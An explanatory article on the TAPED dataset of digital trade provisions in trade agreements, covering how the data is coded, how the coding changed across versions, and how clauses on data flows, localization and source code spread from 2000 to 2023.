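# TAPED: Mira Burri and Rodrigo Polanco's dataset of digital trade provisions in trade agreements

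## What is TAPED, and why was it made?

TAPED (Trade Agreement Provisions on Electronic Commerce and Data) is a public dataset of the rules on digital trade and data in trade agreements concluded since 2000. A team at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland maintains it. For each agreement, researchers answer a fixed list of questions about the text, such as whether the parties promise to let data cross their borders, and record each answer as a number. In September 2026, the dataset covered more than 467 agreements and 130 coded items, according to its home page (Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller, *TAPED*). Anyone can download the file and reuse it for non-commercial purposes.

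The agreements are preferential trade agreements (PTAs), treaties in which two or more parties give each other better trading terms than they give everyone else. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules normally require a member that grants an advantage to one member to grant it to all the others, but they allow PTAs on certain conditions. A PTA can have two parties, like the 2000 agreement between Jordan and the United States, or more, like the 2018 trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), which began with eleven. Besides tariffs, many PTAs have chapters on services, investment and intellectual property, and a growing number have one on electronic commerce.

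### How digital trade rules got into PTAs

Governments were arguing about data crossing borders well before the web. In *Data Flows and Global Trade Law*, Burri (2021) describes how some states in the late 1970s and 1980s, echoing large multinational companies, worried that barriers to information flows would hinder business. They settled for non-binding principles at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. The volume of data has grown enormously since then, and many of the newer controls stop information from leaving a country, rather than from entering it as censorship does.

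The WTO's own agreements were negotiated between 1986 and 1994, so their drafters did not have an online economy in mind. The rules still apply to some online trade. In *US–Gambling*, a dispute over online betting, WTO adjudicators confirmed that a member's commitments on services also cover services delivered electronically. But it can be unclear which commitment applies. Burri gives the example of an online game, which the treaties do not clearly classify as a good, a computer service or an audiovisual service. The classification can make a large financial difference, because virtually every WTO member has to give foreign suppliers of computer services full access and treat them like its own firms, while most members have kept the freedom to discriminate against foreign suppliers of audiovisual services.

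WTO members made an early attempt to deal with this. In 1998 they adopted a Declaration on Global Electronic Commerce and called for a work programme, which four WTO bodies have carried out, according to Elsig and Klotz in *Data Flow-Related Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements*. The programme could have led to adjustments in the rules on goods, services and intellectual property, according to Burri in *Digital Trade*, but it did not. Members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions and kept renewing that promise, but by 2021 they had not made it permanent. Burri (2019) summed up the programme as "great forward-oriented thinking" followed by "no action" in *introducing TAPED*, the slides that presented the dataset at a conference in Bern.

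In *Provisions on Electronic Commerce in Regional Trade Agreements*, a WTO working paper, Monteiro and Teh (2017) suggest that this kind of verdict may be unfair because the programme never had a mandate to write rules. They have a point, but a government that wanted binding rules on data still had to seek them elsewhere. Monteiro and Teh accept that the perception of a standstill, fair or not, moved rule-making into regional agreements (their term for PTAs). In *Digital trade rules in preferential trade agreements*, Elsig and Klotz (2020) also link the WTO's slow progress with a shift towards PTAs since the early 2000s.

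Deadlock in Geneva is probably only half of the explanation, because the United States also actively sought these rules. Under its "Digital Agenda", which took shape with a trade act of 2002, it put digital provisions into agreements with Australia, Chile, Singapore, Peru, South Korea and others, and some of those partners then reused the wording in other treaties. The CPTPP's e-commerce chapter also largely reflects American aims, even though the United States withdrew from the original pact. The eleven remaining countries kept the chapter unchanged.

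Burri calls the resulting body of law "messy and fragmented". Monteiro and Teh are less worried and think that regional and multilateral rules can complement each other. A dataset is useful in either case, because the rules are now spread across hundreds of treaties with different members and wording, and nobody can see a pattern in them without reading and sorting them all.

### The three contested clauses

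Much of what TAPED records is fairly uncontroversial. Burri's slides list paperless trading and electronic contracts among the subjects on which governments broadly agree. Most of the disagreement is over data flows, data localization and source code. The CPTPP is the best place to see what clauses on these subjects do, because many later treaties follow its text.

A data-flow clause concerns sending information abroad. Each CPTPP party "shall allow" electronic transfers of information across its borders, personal data included, as long as they are for the business of a "covered person", which broadly means an investor or service supplier from a member country. A government bound by this clause may not, for example, stop a foreign retailer from sending its customer records to head office. Burri reads the clause as covering most data that travels over the internet, though the word "for" may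 imply that the transfer must have a real connection to the business. "Shall allow" is also a stronger commitment than the one in the 2007 agreement between South Korea and the United States. There, the two countries promised only that they "shall endeavor to refrain" from unnecessary barriers, and it is hard to prove that a party has failed to try.

Localization concerns where computing facilities are. Under Article 14.13 of the CPTPP, a government may not require a business "to use or locate computing facilities in that Party's territory" as a condition for operating there. A state can violate this rule while complying with the data-flow clause, or the reverse. For example, a law that makes a bank's software supplier keep a copy of its files on a local server, but lets other copies go abroad, forces the supplier to use local facilities without blocking any transfer.

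The source-code clause protects the text of a computer program as its programmers wrote it. Article 14.17 bars a government from demanding "transfer of, or access to, source code" as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. The ban covers only mass-market software. It does not apply to custom programs, software for critical infrastructure or terms negotiated in commercial contracts.

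The CPTPP's rules on data flows and localization also have a public-policy exception, which causes most of the legal difficulty. A government may restrict transfers or require local storage to pursue a "legitimate public policy objective", provided the measure is not arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and goes no further than the objective requires. If a country ordered all health records to stay on domestic servers, protecting patients would very likely count as a legitimate objective. The government would then have to show that it holds domestic and foreign firms to the same rule. It would also have to show that a milder measure, such as compulsory encryption, would not have been enough, and a privacy law could fail on that point.

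The test resembles the general exceptions in WTO law. The one large difference is that the WTO agreements list the acceptable objectives, including public morals and the privacy of individuals, while the CPTPP does not. Burri thinks this gives governments more room to regulate but makes the law less certain. Both points seem right, because nobody knows how broadly "legitimate" will be interpreted until a panel rules on it. Financial services have their own, less strict rules, and government procurement is exempt.

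The case for data-flow and localization clauses is mainly economic. Burri argues that cloud computing, connected devices and artificial intelligence would not function if states restricted the movement of data across borders, and that manufacturers and logistics firms depend on this movement as much as search engines do. Countries that hold data back also harm themselves. The argument for the source-code clause is narrower. Software companies fear that once a government has a copy of their code, they could lose their intellectual property or have the code's security cracked.

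Burri is also one of the critics. The CPTPP requires each party to have a legal framework for protecting personal information, but it sets no minimum standard, and a footnote lets a country comply by enforcing the privacy promises that companies make voluntarily. Burri concludes that the treaty puts trade ahead of privacy and may even lower some standards. Limiting the clauses to harmless data would be difficult, because the treaties generally do not distinguish personal from other information, and a company with enough data can often re-identify people in records without names. The European Union, which treats privacy as a fundamental right, avoided data-flow commitments for years for similar reasons, while the United States, which has a weaker and patchier privacy regime, pushed for them.

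The concern about source code is that Article 14.17 forbids regulators to keep a mass-market program off the market until their engineers have read its code. The exclusion of critical infrastructure reduces this concern, since a hidden flaw could do the most damage in systems such as power grids, but ordinary consumer products are still covered. In an article on digital trade law and human rights, Burri names source code and data flows among the subjects of these treaties and argues that many such provisions, and the changes they trigger in domestic regulation, have "serious human rights implications". She says scholars and officials have discussed the danger to personal data but have often ignored the other rights at stake.

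### Who built the dataset

The Swiss National Science Foundation paid for the first version of TAPED through "The Governance of Big Data in Trade Agreements", a project it funded from 2017 to 2021 under its Big Data research programme. Mira Burri of Lucerne and Manfred Elsig of the University of Bern led the project. An older edition of the University of Lucerne's *TAPED* home page lists Rodrigo Polanco as the postdoctoral fellow, Rahel Schär and Sebastian Klotz as doctoral fellows, and Rutendo Tavengerwei and Ximena Montenegro Huerta as research assistants. Project members were using the data well before their public release. In a December 2018 draft of *Data flow-related provisions in preferential trade agreements*, Elsig and Klotz (2018) thank Burri, Polanco and Schär for collecting the data.

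*Digital Trade Provisions in Preferential Trade Agreements* (Burri and Polanco 2020) publicly introduced the dataset in early 2020, in the *Journal of International Economic Law* (volume 23, issue 1, pages 187–220; the home page gives 1–34). The paper explains the method and then surveys how digital trade provisions have evolved since 2000. Next it compares different treaties' rules on selected subjects, chiefly paperless trading and the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and it ends the survey with what was then very recent rule-making on data flows. Its stated goal is to uncover the variety and complexity of the norms and so show the dataset's value.

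Mark Wu had already published a survey of digital trade provisions in 2017, as had Monteiro and Teh. Monteiro and Teh covered the 275 agreements that were in force and notified to the WTO in May of that year, and looked mostly for provisions that mention e-commerce explicitly. Burri and Polanco claimed that their mapping was comprehensive. TAPED starts only in 2000, but it includes agreements that have not been notified to the WTO or entered into force. It also includes provisions that relate to digital trade indirectly, such as those on intellectual property. Both teams read annexes and side documents as well as the main texts. TAPED's Lucerne team also graded how far each provision binds the parties, partly to make the data useful to scholars of international relations.

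TAPED's broader scope makes a large difference to the counts. Of the 347 agreements in the version that Burri used for the 2021 chapter, 184 had provisions related to digital trade in the broad sense, but only 109 had provisions specifically on e-commerce. Quoting 184 as the number of agreements with e-commerce provisions would overstate it by more than two thirds. TAPED also draws on the older survey. Its first codebook, Burri and Polanco (2020), *Codebook Big Data Trade Agreements*, uses Monteiro and Teh's list of search words to determine whether an agreement has any e-commerce provisions.

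When the Swiss project ended in 2021, the dataset moved to a new project, "TRADE LAW 4.0", which Burri leads and the European Research Council funds until 2026. In *TAPED Codebook*, Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller (2025) credit Polanco with a central part in initially creating the dataset. They list a different team for its continuation: María Vásquez Callo-Müller as postdoctoral fellow, Anja Mesmer and Kholofelo Kugler as doctoral fellows, and Kristin Jung as research assistant.

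This change of project and staff is probably why TAPED is cited under different authors' names. The team asks users on the home page to cite every version from 2022 onwards as the work of Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, while the 2020 article is by Burri and Polanco. However, *Codebook TAPED* (Burri, Vasquez and Polanco, 2022), the codebook of January 2022, has all three surnames in its file name, and *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024), an update on the dataset, cites TAPED with Kugler as a third author. Anyone tracing studies that have used the dataset has to search under all of these names, and should note the date of the version because the team changed some of its coding rules over time.

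## How does TAPED turn a treaty into data?

TAPED is a spreadsheet with one row for each agreement and one column for each coded item. To fill in a row, the Lucerne team finds the treaty's text, checks that the treaty qualifies, looks for the relevant provisions and enters a number for each item. The codebooks set out the rules for these steps.

### Which treaties get a row

The treaty texts come mostly from public collections. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller's codebook of September 2025 lists the databases of the WTO, the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Organization of American States, the World Trade Institute's Design of Trade Agreements Database, governments' websites and several smaller sources. If nobody has published a treaty's official text yet, the team adds a row for the treaty but enters "N/C" ("not coded") until the text appears.

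To qualify, a treaty must bind its parties and contain a preferential trade component. This rules out the non-binding "digital partnerships" that some governments have agreed on. The treaty does not have to be in force. TAPED also includes agreements that have ended, and has columns for their dates and status. In September 2025 it included 43 that had been terminated or replaced, so anyone who wants only current law has to filter them out. Upgrades have their own rows, with cross-references to the original treaty. Australia and Singapore, for example, signed a trade agreement in 2003 and upgraded it with a digital economy agreement (DEA) in 2020.

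The requirement of a preferential component is hard to apply to some DEAs. For example, TAPED includes the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed in 2020 as a separate treaty that does not cut tariffs on goods. Including it makes sense for a dataset on digital trade, but economists who combine TAPED with tariff data will find a few agreements without such cuts.

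### Finding the provisions

Coders start with thirteen search terms taken from Monteiro and Teh, such as "electronic", "digital", "online", "paperless" and "telecommunication". Both the January 2020 and the September 2025 codebooks misprint one of the terms, the abbreviation for information and communications technology, as "ITC". A person would recognize the error, but a text search for "ITC" would miss "ICT". Some newer items have their own keywords. For AI, these are "Artificial Intelligence", "AI" and "AI Governance Frameworks".

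A provision counts wherever it is in the treaty, but its location can determine which column it goes into. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller have one item for data-flow clauses inside the e-commerce chapter and another for those outside it. Four more items cover references to data flows in the rules on telecommunications, computer services, audiovisual services and financial services, and a seventh covers the intellectual property chapter. Localization clauses have two columns, also split by whether the clause is inside the e-commerce chapter.

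A researcher's choice of columns can change when data-flow rules appear to have begun. Burri's 2019 slides list the 2007 Korea–US agreement as the first with general provisions on data flows, but list a November 2000 agreement between New Zealand and Singapore as the first with specific ones, on financial information and data processing. Including the column for financial services therefore moves the starting date from 2007 to 2000.

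The 2025 codebook also defines an e-commerce chapter broadly, to include dedicated sub-sections of other chapters and separate annexes, protocols and joint statements.

The same slides describe the coding as "manual double-coding plus digital coding". Double-coding normally means that two people code a text separately and then compare their answers. The digital part was presumably a computer keyword search. Researchers who double-code often report how frequently the two coders agreed, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Neither the January 2020 codebook nor the September 2025 one gives such a figure, explains how coders settle disagreements, or mentions double-coding, so the codebooks alone don't show how often two careful coders would differ. They would probably agree on electronic invoicing, since a treaty either mentions it or does not. They are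 more likely to disagree about technological neutrality, a principle that has several versions according to the codebooks, and about how binding a clause is.

### Grading how far a provision binds

For most items, a "yes" also comes with a grade. Burri and Polanco's codebook of January 2020 has three:

- **Soft (1):** a commitment to make "best efforts", which another party cannot enforce.
- **Mixed (2):** a combination of soft and hard commitments. Coders also used this grade when a treaty was only partially applicable, for instance when parties took on some provisions of the WTO's intellectual property agreement but not all of them.
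- **Hard (3):** a commitment that another party can enforce, in the sense that it could eventually bring a claim under the treaty's dispute settlement procedure.

Coders look mainly at the verbs. "Shall" and "must" are signs of a hard commitment, while "promote" and "recognize the importance" are signs of a soft one. A second verb can weaken the first, so "shall endeavour" is soft. Provisions on cooperation are soft unless the treaty spells out an obligation to cooperate in particular areas, within a specific framework and time.

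The January 2022 codebook by Burri and colleagues kept these three grades, but the team had reduced them to two by November 2023. *The Evolution of Digital Trade Law* (Burri, Vásquez Callo-Müller and Kugler, 2024) reports that the team merged the mixed grade into the soft one. Soft is still coded as 1, but hard is now coded as 2.

The team also changed what "hard" means. The scale draws on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who rank legal commitments by obligation, precision and delegation. Delegation means giving a third party, such as a tribunal, the power to interpret and apply the rules. In the 2025 codebook, Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller set delegation aside and define a hard commitment as a mandatory one. They record in separate columns whether dispute settlement applies to all, some or none of the e-commerce provisions, and whether the treaty explicitly excludes the whole chapter from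 dispute settlement.

This is an improvement, because a state can be bound by a promise even if no tribunal can hear a complaint about it. But the revision is incomplete. The 2025 codebook still defines soft commitments as those another party cannot enforce, so a mandatory clause without dispute settlement fits both definitions, though a footnote clarifies that it should count as hard. The revision also dropped a useful rule from the old section on mixed commitments, which told coders to choose "hard" when a treaty had both hard and soft commitments on exactly the same topic.

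### Three data-flow clauses under two codebooks

The CPTPP, the Korea–US agreement and the 2019 US–Japan digital trade agreement show what the revision changes. The grades below come from applying the written rules, and the team's entries could differ.

| Data-flow clause | January 2020 rules | September 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP: "shall allow" transfers | Hard (3) | Hard (2); dispute settlement applies |
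| Korea–US: "shall endeavor to refrain" from barriers | Soft (1) | Soft (1); dispute settlement recorded separately |
| US–Japan: mandatory, but no dispute settlement | Soft (1) by the definition, hard (3) by the verb | Hard (2); dispute settlement does not apply |

The CPTPP clause is the easiest of the three to grade. It uses "shall" without a weakening verb, and the treaty's dispute settlement procedure covers the e-commerce chapter. The same article has softer language recognizing that each party may have its own rules on transfers, but under the old tie-break the whole item still counts as hard. Burri's slides describe later treaties with largely the same wording as having "similar hard rules on data flows", which supports this result. Under the 2025 rules, the public-policy exception goes in a separate yes/no column and does not lower the grade.

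The word "endeavor" makes the Korea–US clause soft under both codebooks. The clause still counts as a data-flow clause, and Burri and Polanco quote its wording as an example for that item. Anyone who counts every non-zero answer will therefore count this promise to try together with the CPTPP's obligation. The verb marks the clause as soft more clearly than the old definition of "soft" does, because if a treaty opens its whole e-commerce chapter to dispute settlement, the other party can bring a claim over "shall endeavor", though it would struggle to win.

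The agreement between the United States and Japan commits both countries not to prohibit or restrict cross-border transfers, but it has no dispute settlement provision. A coder following the 2020 definition could not call this commitment hard, because Japan has no procedure for bringing a claim against the United States, while one going by the codebook's sample verbs would call it hard. The 2025 rules remove most of this doubt.

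The team seems to follow the newer rule in practice. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a 2020 agreement among fifteen Asia-Pacific countries, excludes its e-commerce chapter from dispute settlement for now, but Burri and colleagues list its data-flow article as binding.

The main risk in working with several versions is misreading the code 2, which means "mixed" in the older files and "hard" in the newer ones. Changing every old 2 to a 1 and every old 3 to a 2 would mostly solve this, but a mandatory clause without dispute settlement could have received a 1 under the old rules and should now be a 2.

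### What each version counts

The first total comes from Burri's slides, and those for 2022 to 2024 come from two University of Lucerne news items, *Updated TAPED Dataset Published Today!* and *Updated TAPED Dataset 2024 Released!* (2024).

| Version | Agreements | Coded items | What the number of agreements covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 345 | 84 | Agreements concluded from 2000 to June 2019 | Burri |
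| January 2022 | – | 105 | – | Burri and colleagues |
| November 2022 | 384 | 116 | Coded agreements | University of Lucerne |
| November 2023 | 430 | 124 | All agreements in the release, including older ones previously left out | University of Lucerne |
| November 2024 | 465 | 130 | Coded agreements | University of Lucerne |
| September 2025 | 477 | 130 | All recorded agreements, even if uncoded; no annexes or accession agreements | Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller |
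| September 2026 | "more than 467" | 130 | Agreements concluded since 2000; basis not explained | Burri and Vasquez Callo-Müller |

Sources disagree on a few of these figures. Burri and colleagues give 432 agreements for November 2023, including treaties that never entered into force or were later replaced. They also say that TAPED began with 90 items, not 84. Their figure fits the later total better, since adding the 34 new items they report gives 124. The current 130 seems to include items the team no longer codes, because the 2025 codebook still lists them and describes the total as items "coded so far".

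The 2025 codebook explains its total most clearly. Its 477 agreements include those without digital trade provisions, so that users can calculate what share of all PTAs regulate digital trade. Accession agreements, by which a country joins an existing treaty or bloc, bring the total to 489. Some of the 477 had no published text, so part of the increase from 465 the year before may come from counting all recorded agreements instead of only coded ones.

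The figure for 2026 is odd because TAPED keeps treaties that have ended, so its total should not fall from one year to the next. "More than 467" would still be true if the total were 477 or higher. The home page may leave out agreements the team has not coded, or the figure may be out of date or mistyped. Anyone who needs an exact total for 2026 can count the rows in the spreadsheet of 9 September and state which ones they left out.

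The home page still has earlier spreadsheets and codebooks, so readers can check an older study against the data it used. An older edition of the page offered spreadsheets from October 2020 and June 2021 "including EU drafts". Users who want only concluded treaties have to remove these drafts.

All versions are under a Creative Commons licence (BY-NC-SA 4.0). Users who credit the source may copy the data and adapt it, for example by correcting the coding, but they need permission for commercial use. If they share an adapted version, they must use the same licence.

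### What breaks comparisons over time

TAPED's figures for past years change because the team keeps finding older treaties. The October 2019 version had 345 agreements up to June of that year. By November 2023, Burri and colleagues counted 383 up to December 2019. Some of the 38 extra agreements must date from the second half of 2019, but the University of Lucerne confirms that the 2023 release added treaties that earlier ones had omitted. The increase in the total between releases is therefore a poor measure of how many treaties governments signed in that time.

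The number of agreements with a dedicated e-commerce chapter also changed, from 77 in the 2019 slides to 122 in the November 2023 data. Of those 122, 96 date from before 2020. The added treaties probably account for part of the increase from 77 to 96. The broader definition of a chapter may also have contributed, since the January 2022 codebook mentions sub-sections but not annexes, protocols or joint statements.

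The number of pre-2020 agreements with any provisions related to digital trade fell from 182 to 170, even though the dataset had grown. The team must have recoded some agreements or narrowed what it counts as related to digital trade, because changes in the treaties themselves can't explain the drop.

The team has also stopped coding some items. Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller explain that they coded market access commitments in telecommunications, financial and computer services only until June 2022, because more specialized datasets cover them. They coded whether an agreement resembled the American or the European model only until 2020, because newer treaties, including the EU's own, had converged on various points and the distinction had become less useful. The 2025 codebook also lacks the first version's item for provisions that impose or allow data localization.

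Other items have moved or lost detail. Since 2023, if a treaty's ban on customs duties says that internal taxes are still allowed, coders record this under customs duties instead of under general tax exclusions. This change alone could make the number of tax exclusions appear to fall. Coders used to grade the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions as soft, mixed or hard, but now they record only yes or no. A treaty that merely recognizes the current practice of not charging duties gets the same "yes" as one that prohibits them. However, seven new sub-items describe the ban in more detail, including whether it covers the content of a transmission and whether it depends on the outcome of the WTO's work programme. The team worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to add items on the scope of these bans in 2023.

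The largest gap is in "new data economy issues", a group of ten items that includes AI, digital identities, digital inclusion and financial technology. According to a footnote in the 2025 codebook, the team coded these only for agreements signed after 2021, except for the item on government procurement. The footnote may not be exact, because the codebook's example for the item on technical standards is a 2016 agreement between Georgia and the European Free Trade Association. But taken literally, it would leave DEPA's article on AI uncoded, because DEPA dates from 2020.

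For these older agreements, the correct entry is "N/C", not zero. A researcher who converted every "N/C" to zero would find no AI provisions until 2022 and then a sudden increase. The same conversion would make services market access commitments seem to disappear after June 2022.

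## How far have data-flow, localization and source-code clauses spread?

Most trade agreements still have none of the contested clauses on data flows, localization or source code, but newer agreements include them far more often than older ones did. When Burri presented TAPED in October 2019, 182 of its 345 agreements had provisions related to digital trade, 107 had provisions specifically on e-commerce and 77 had a dedicated chapter. In *Regeln zum digitalen Handel in Handelsabkommen*, slides for a January 2020 seminar on Swiss foreign economic policy, Schär (2020) counted only 27 agreements with a general data-flow clause, 13 with a localization clause and 10 with a source-code clause.

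### The first clauses

The first e-commerce provision in the dataset is Article 7 of the agreement that Jordan and the United States signed on 24 October 2000. On 17 February 2003, Australia and Singapore signed the first agreement with a dedicated e-commerce chapter.

Sources disagree about which agreement had the first general data-flow clause. Elsig and Klotz name the Korea–US agreement of 2007, as do Burri's slides, but Burri's 2021 chapter names a 2006 agreement in which Taiwan and Nicaragua affirmed the importance of working "to maintain cross-border flows of information". That agreement only listed data flows among the subjects on which the two governments would cooperate, so Korea–US is the better choice for anyone looking for the first promise about a government's own rules. Seven more agreements signed between 2008 and 2015, three of them Canadian, have wording similar to Taiwan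 and Nicaragua's.

Mexico and Panama agreed to the first binding data-flow clause in 2014. Each "shall allow" people and companies to send electronic information into and out of its territory, but only in accordance with the applicable law on personal data. This condition weakens the promise, since a country could restrict transfers by tightening its privacy law. The first localization and source-code clauses appeared in a 2015 agreement between Japan and Mongolia.

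### How the CPTPP wording spread

Other agreements used the CPTPP's wording before the CPTPP existed. In 2015, the Pacific Alliance (Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru) modeled amendments to its trade protocol on the draft of the original trans-Pacific pact, which governments were still negotiating. Chile and Uruguay followed in 2016, as did Australia and Singapore when they updated their agreement.

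Burri's slides list six more agreements with binding rules on data flows in largely the same words. They are Argentina–Chile (2017), Singapore–Sri Lanka, Australia–Peru, Brazil–Chile and the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement or USMCA (all 2018), and Australia–Indonesia (2019). All of these agreements, including the two from 2016, have at least one CPTPP member as a party. The wording seems to have spread mainly because countries that had already accepted it proposed it to their next partner. Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Uruguay agreed to it without being CPTPP members.

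The early totals slightly exaggerate this spread. Schär's ten agreements with source-code clauses include the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, which never took effect, its successor, the CPTPP, and an update of the EU's agreement with Mexico that was still under negotiation. Counting both trans-Pacific texts follows TAPED's rules, but a count of governments bound by a source-code clause should include only the CPTPP.

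### The clause counts of November 2023

The most detailed figures come from Burri and colleagues, whose data covered 432 agreements in November 2023. The table gives the number of agreements with each type of provision, followed by the number in which it is binding. A provision counts as binding if its wording is mandatory, whether or not dispute settlement applies.

| Provision | All 432 agreements | 383 agreements, 2000–2019 | 49 agreements, January 2020 to November 2023 |
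|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | 49 (30 binding) | 30 (14 binding) | 19 (16 binding) |
| Localization | 32 (30 binding) | 16 (14 binding) | 16 (16 binding) |
| Source code | 23 (22 binding) | 11 (11 binding) | 12 (11 binding) |
| Data protection | 145 (41 binding) | 113 (25 binding) | 32 (16 binding) |

The totals for data protection, and the 14 binding localization clauses from before 2020, follow from the article's other figures.

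Data-flow clauses appeared in 8% of agreements before 2020 and 39% afterwards. The proportional increase was even larger for localization clauses, from 4% to 33%, and source-code clauses, from 3% to 24%. In less than four years, governments signed 16 agreements with localization clauses, as many as in the previous twenty years. They also signed one more agreement with a source-code clause than in those twenty years. The article's footnote on localization names only 15 of the 16 agreements, but one agreement makes little difference to the trend.

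The three rows overlap. One article of the 2020 Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom counts as both a data-flow and a localization clause, and so does one in the EU's agreement with New Zealand. Part of the rise in these two rows therefore comes from counting the same articles in both.

Burri and colleagues point out that localization clauses are consistently binding, while data-flow clauses vary more. Much of this difference probably reflects when the clauses were written. Soft data-flow clauses were common between 2006 and 2015, when almost no governments were negotiating about localization. By the time localization clauses appeared, the trans-Pacific negotiators had drafted a binding text that others could copy. The gap is small among agreements signed since 2020, in which 16 of 19 data-flow clauses and all 16 localization clauses are binding.

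The data-flow row also leaves out rules that cover only one industry, which are much more common. Schär found data-flow provisions in the financial services rules of 69 agreements and in the telecommunications rules of 64, all but one of them hard commitments. A bank may therefore have a treaty right to send data abroad from a country where a retailer has no such right.

Data protection shows the opposite pattern. A third of all agreements have a provision on it, but fewer than three in ten of these provisions are binding. The binding share rose from 22% in agreements made before 2020 to 50% in those made since. This rise is less certain than the one for data flows, because the count of binding privacy provisions has varied widely between versions of the dataset. Schär counted 25 binding provisions among 84 and graded another 28 as mixed. Burri's 2021 chapter had 8 among 89, and the November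 2023 data have 25 among 113 for the years before 2020. The count of binding data-flow clauses for roughly the same years barely changed, from 12 in the first two sources to 14 in the third. In every version, most privacy provisions are not fully binding, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

Provisions on other widely accepted subjects are also mostly non-binding. Of the 107 agreements with provisions on paperless trading, only 19 have binding ones. For automated customs procedures, it is 26 of 106. Governments tend to make weak commitments on the subjects they agree on most easily, and strong commitments on the most contested subjects now appear in only a few treaties. One likely reason is that a government opposed to free data flows can leave the clause out, whereas few would object to promising to "endeavour" to accept electronic customs forms.

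Binding clauses can also have wide exceptions. Burri and colleagues find that digital trade chapters frequently exclude government procurement, data held by or for the government, internal taxes, financial services and audiovisual services. Many treaties also include public-policy and national security exceptions. They conclude that a treaty must be analysed closely to tell how much freedom to regulate a government has kept. The 30 binding data-flow clauses are therefore not equally strong.

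The article is inconsistent about how often dispute settlement applies to the digital trade chapters from 2020 to 2023. It says "less than half" but gives the number as 28 of 49 agreements, which is 57%. The figure of 28 is also hard to reconcile with the article's count of only 26 agreements with a separate digital trade chapter. The footnote lists 17 agreements, or 35% of the 49, which fits "less than half". Until someone counts the entries in the spreadsheet, 17 is the better figure to use, as a minimum. In Monteiro and Teh's older survey, dispute settlement fully covered the e-commerce provisions of 58 of 76 agreements. Coverage may have fallen since then, but the two teams' samples differ too much to be sure.

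### Why the overall share looks flat

The share of agreements in the dataset with any digital trade provision barely changed over six years. It was 53% in October 2019 (182 of 345), 50% in November 2023 (214 of 432) and 52% in September 2025 (247 of 477, according to Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller). This share does not reflect other changes over the period.

The figures are flat because a treaty from 2002 that says nothing about digital trade stays in the total forever, and many of the older agreements that the team has added since 2019 have no digital provisions either. Separating the November 2023 data by date of signature shows the trend much better:

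| Agreements signed | Total | With digital trade provisions | With a dedicated chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2015 | 315 | 115 (37%) | 63 (20%) |
| 2016–2019 | 68 | 55 (81%) | 33 (49%) |
| January 2020 to November 2023 | 49 | 44 (90%) | 26 (53%) |

Burri and colleagues give the figures for the two later periods, and the first row is the totals minus those figures. Most of the change happened around the middle of the 2010s. The later rise from 81% to 90% is small. At the earlier rate, about 40 of the 49 newest agreements would have had digital provisions instead of 44. The share also has little room left to grow. Burri (2020) already reported in slides from November 2020 that all agreements from 2019 and 2020 had such provisions, although five of the 49 in the later count do not.

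The share of agreements with a dedicated chapter is a better guide to change over the whole dataset. It rose from 22% in October 2019 to 28% in November 2023 and 31% in September 2025, when 149 agreements had one. The broader definition of a chapter probably accounts for some of the increase.

The counts for data-flow, localization and source-code clauses end in November 2023. Later sources update the totals for agreements and chapters but not for individual clauses. In *Trade, Law and Development* (2025), for example, Burri counts 465 agreements up to November 2024, of which 231 have provisions on digital trade and 135 have chapters on it. Anyone who needs current clause counts has to take them from the columns of the September 2026 spreadsheet.

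### Who drove the change

The United States led the push for these clauses until about 2019, then reduced its role. On 24 October 2023 it withdrew its proposals on data flows, localization and source code from the WTO's e-commerce negotiations. The US trade office said it wanted to evaluate provisions that might "prejudice or hinder" domestic policy. By 2025 Burri was describing this as a definitive retreat from the role of "rule-pusher" and Singapore as the new leader.

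Singapore's main instrument is the digital economy agreement (DEA). Burri and colleagues count five DEAs signed between 2019 and 2022, and Singapore is a party to all but the one between the United States and Japan. All five forbid the parties to prohibit cross-border data flows, subject to public-policy exceptions, and ban localization requirements. They are also long. DEPA, Singapore's agreement with Chile and New Zealand, has nearly 11,000 words, while the average e-commerce chapter in 2019 had about 2,500.

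It is unclear whether all the DEAs comply with WTO law, which lets countries favour each other in a goods agreement only if it covers "substantially all the trade" between them. A similar test applies to services. Three of the five DEAs upgrade ordinary trade agreements, so the question hardly arises for them. But DEPA and the US–Japan agreement are standalone agreements, and Burri and colleagues doubt that either would pass these tests. Neither had been notified to the WTO when they wrote.

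Burri and colleagues list the 16 agreements signed since 2020 that contain binding data-flow clauses. Singapore is party to six, as is the United Kingdom, which had to negotiate new trade treaties after leaving the EU. One agreement includes both countries, so together they account for 11 of the 16. The United States is party to none. Much of the jump from 8% to 39% therefore reflects a few governments that were signing many agreements at the time, which makes it look less like a worldwide change of mind. However, counting treaties understates the reach of RCEP, which covers fifteen countries but counts only once.

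The EU moved more slowly. In its 2018 agreement with Japan, and in the text it was negotiating with Mexico, it promised only to "reassess" within three years whether the treaty needed provisions on data flows. Its later agreements with the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Chile included commitments on data flows, and it has since concluded an update to the Japan agreement. Burri and colleagues call this a conditional regime, because the EU ties these commitments to the high standards of its data protection law.

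An EU draft that Schär quotes would let each party adopt "the safeguards it deems appropriate" to protect personal data, including rules on sending data abroad. A CPTPP government that restricts transfers has to show that its measure goes no further than necessary, whereas the EU's draft would let each party make that judgement itself, at least for privacy. The EU also tends to reserve a broad "right to regulate", which Burri and colleagues think could undermine its commitments. The EU has good reasons to protect privacy this way, but companies could rely on such a clause much less than on the CPTPP's, even though both count as binding in TAPED.

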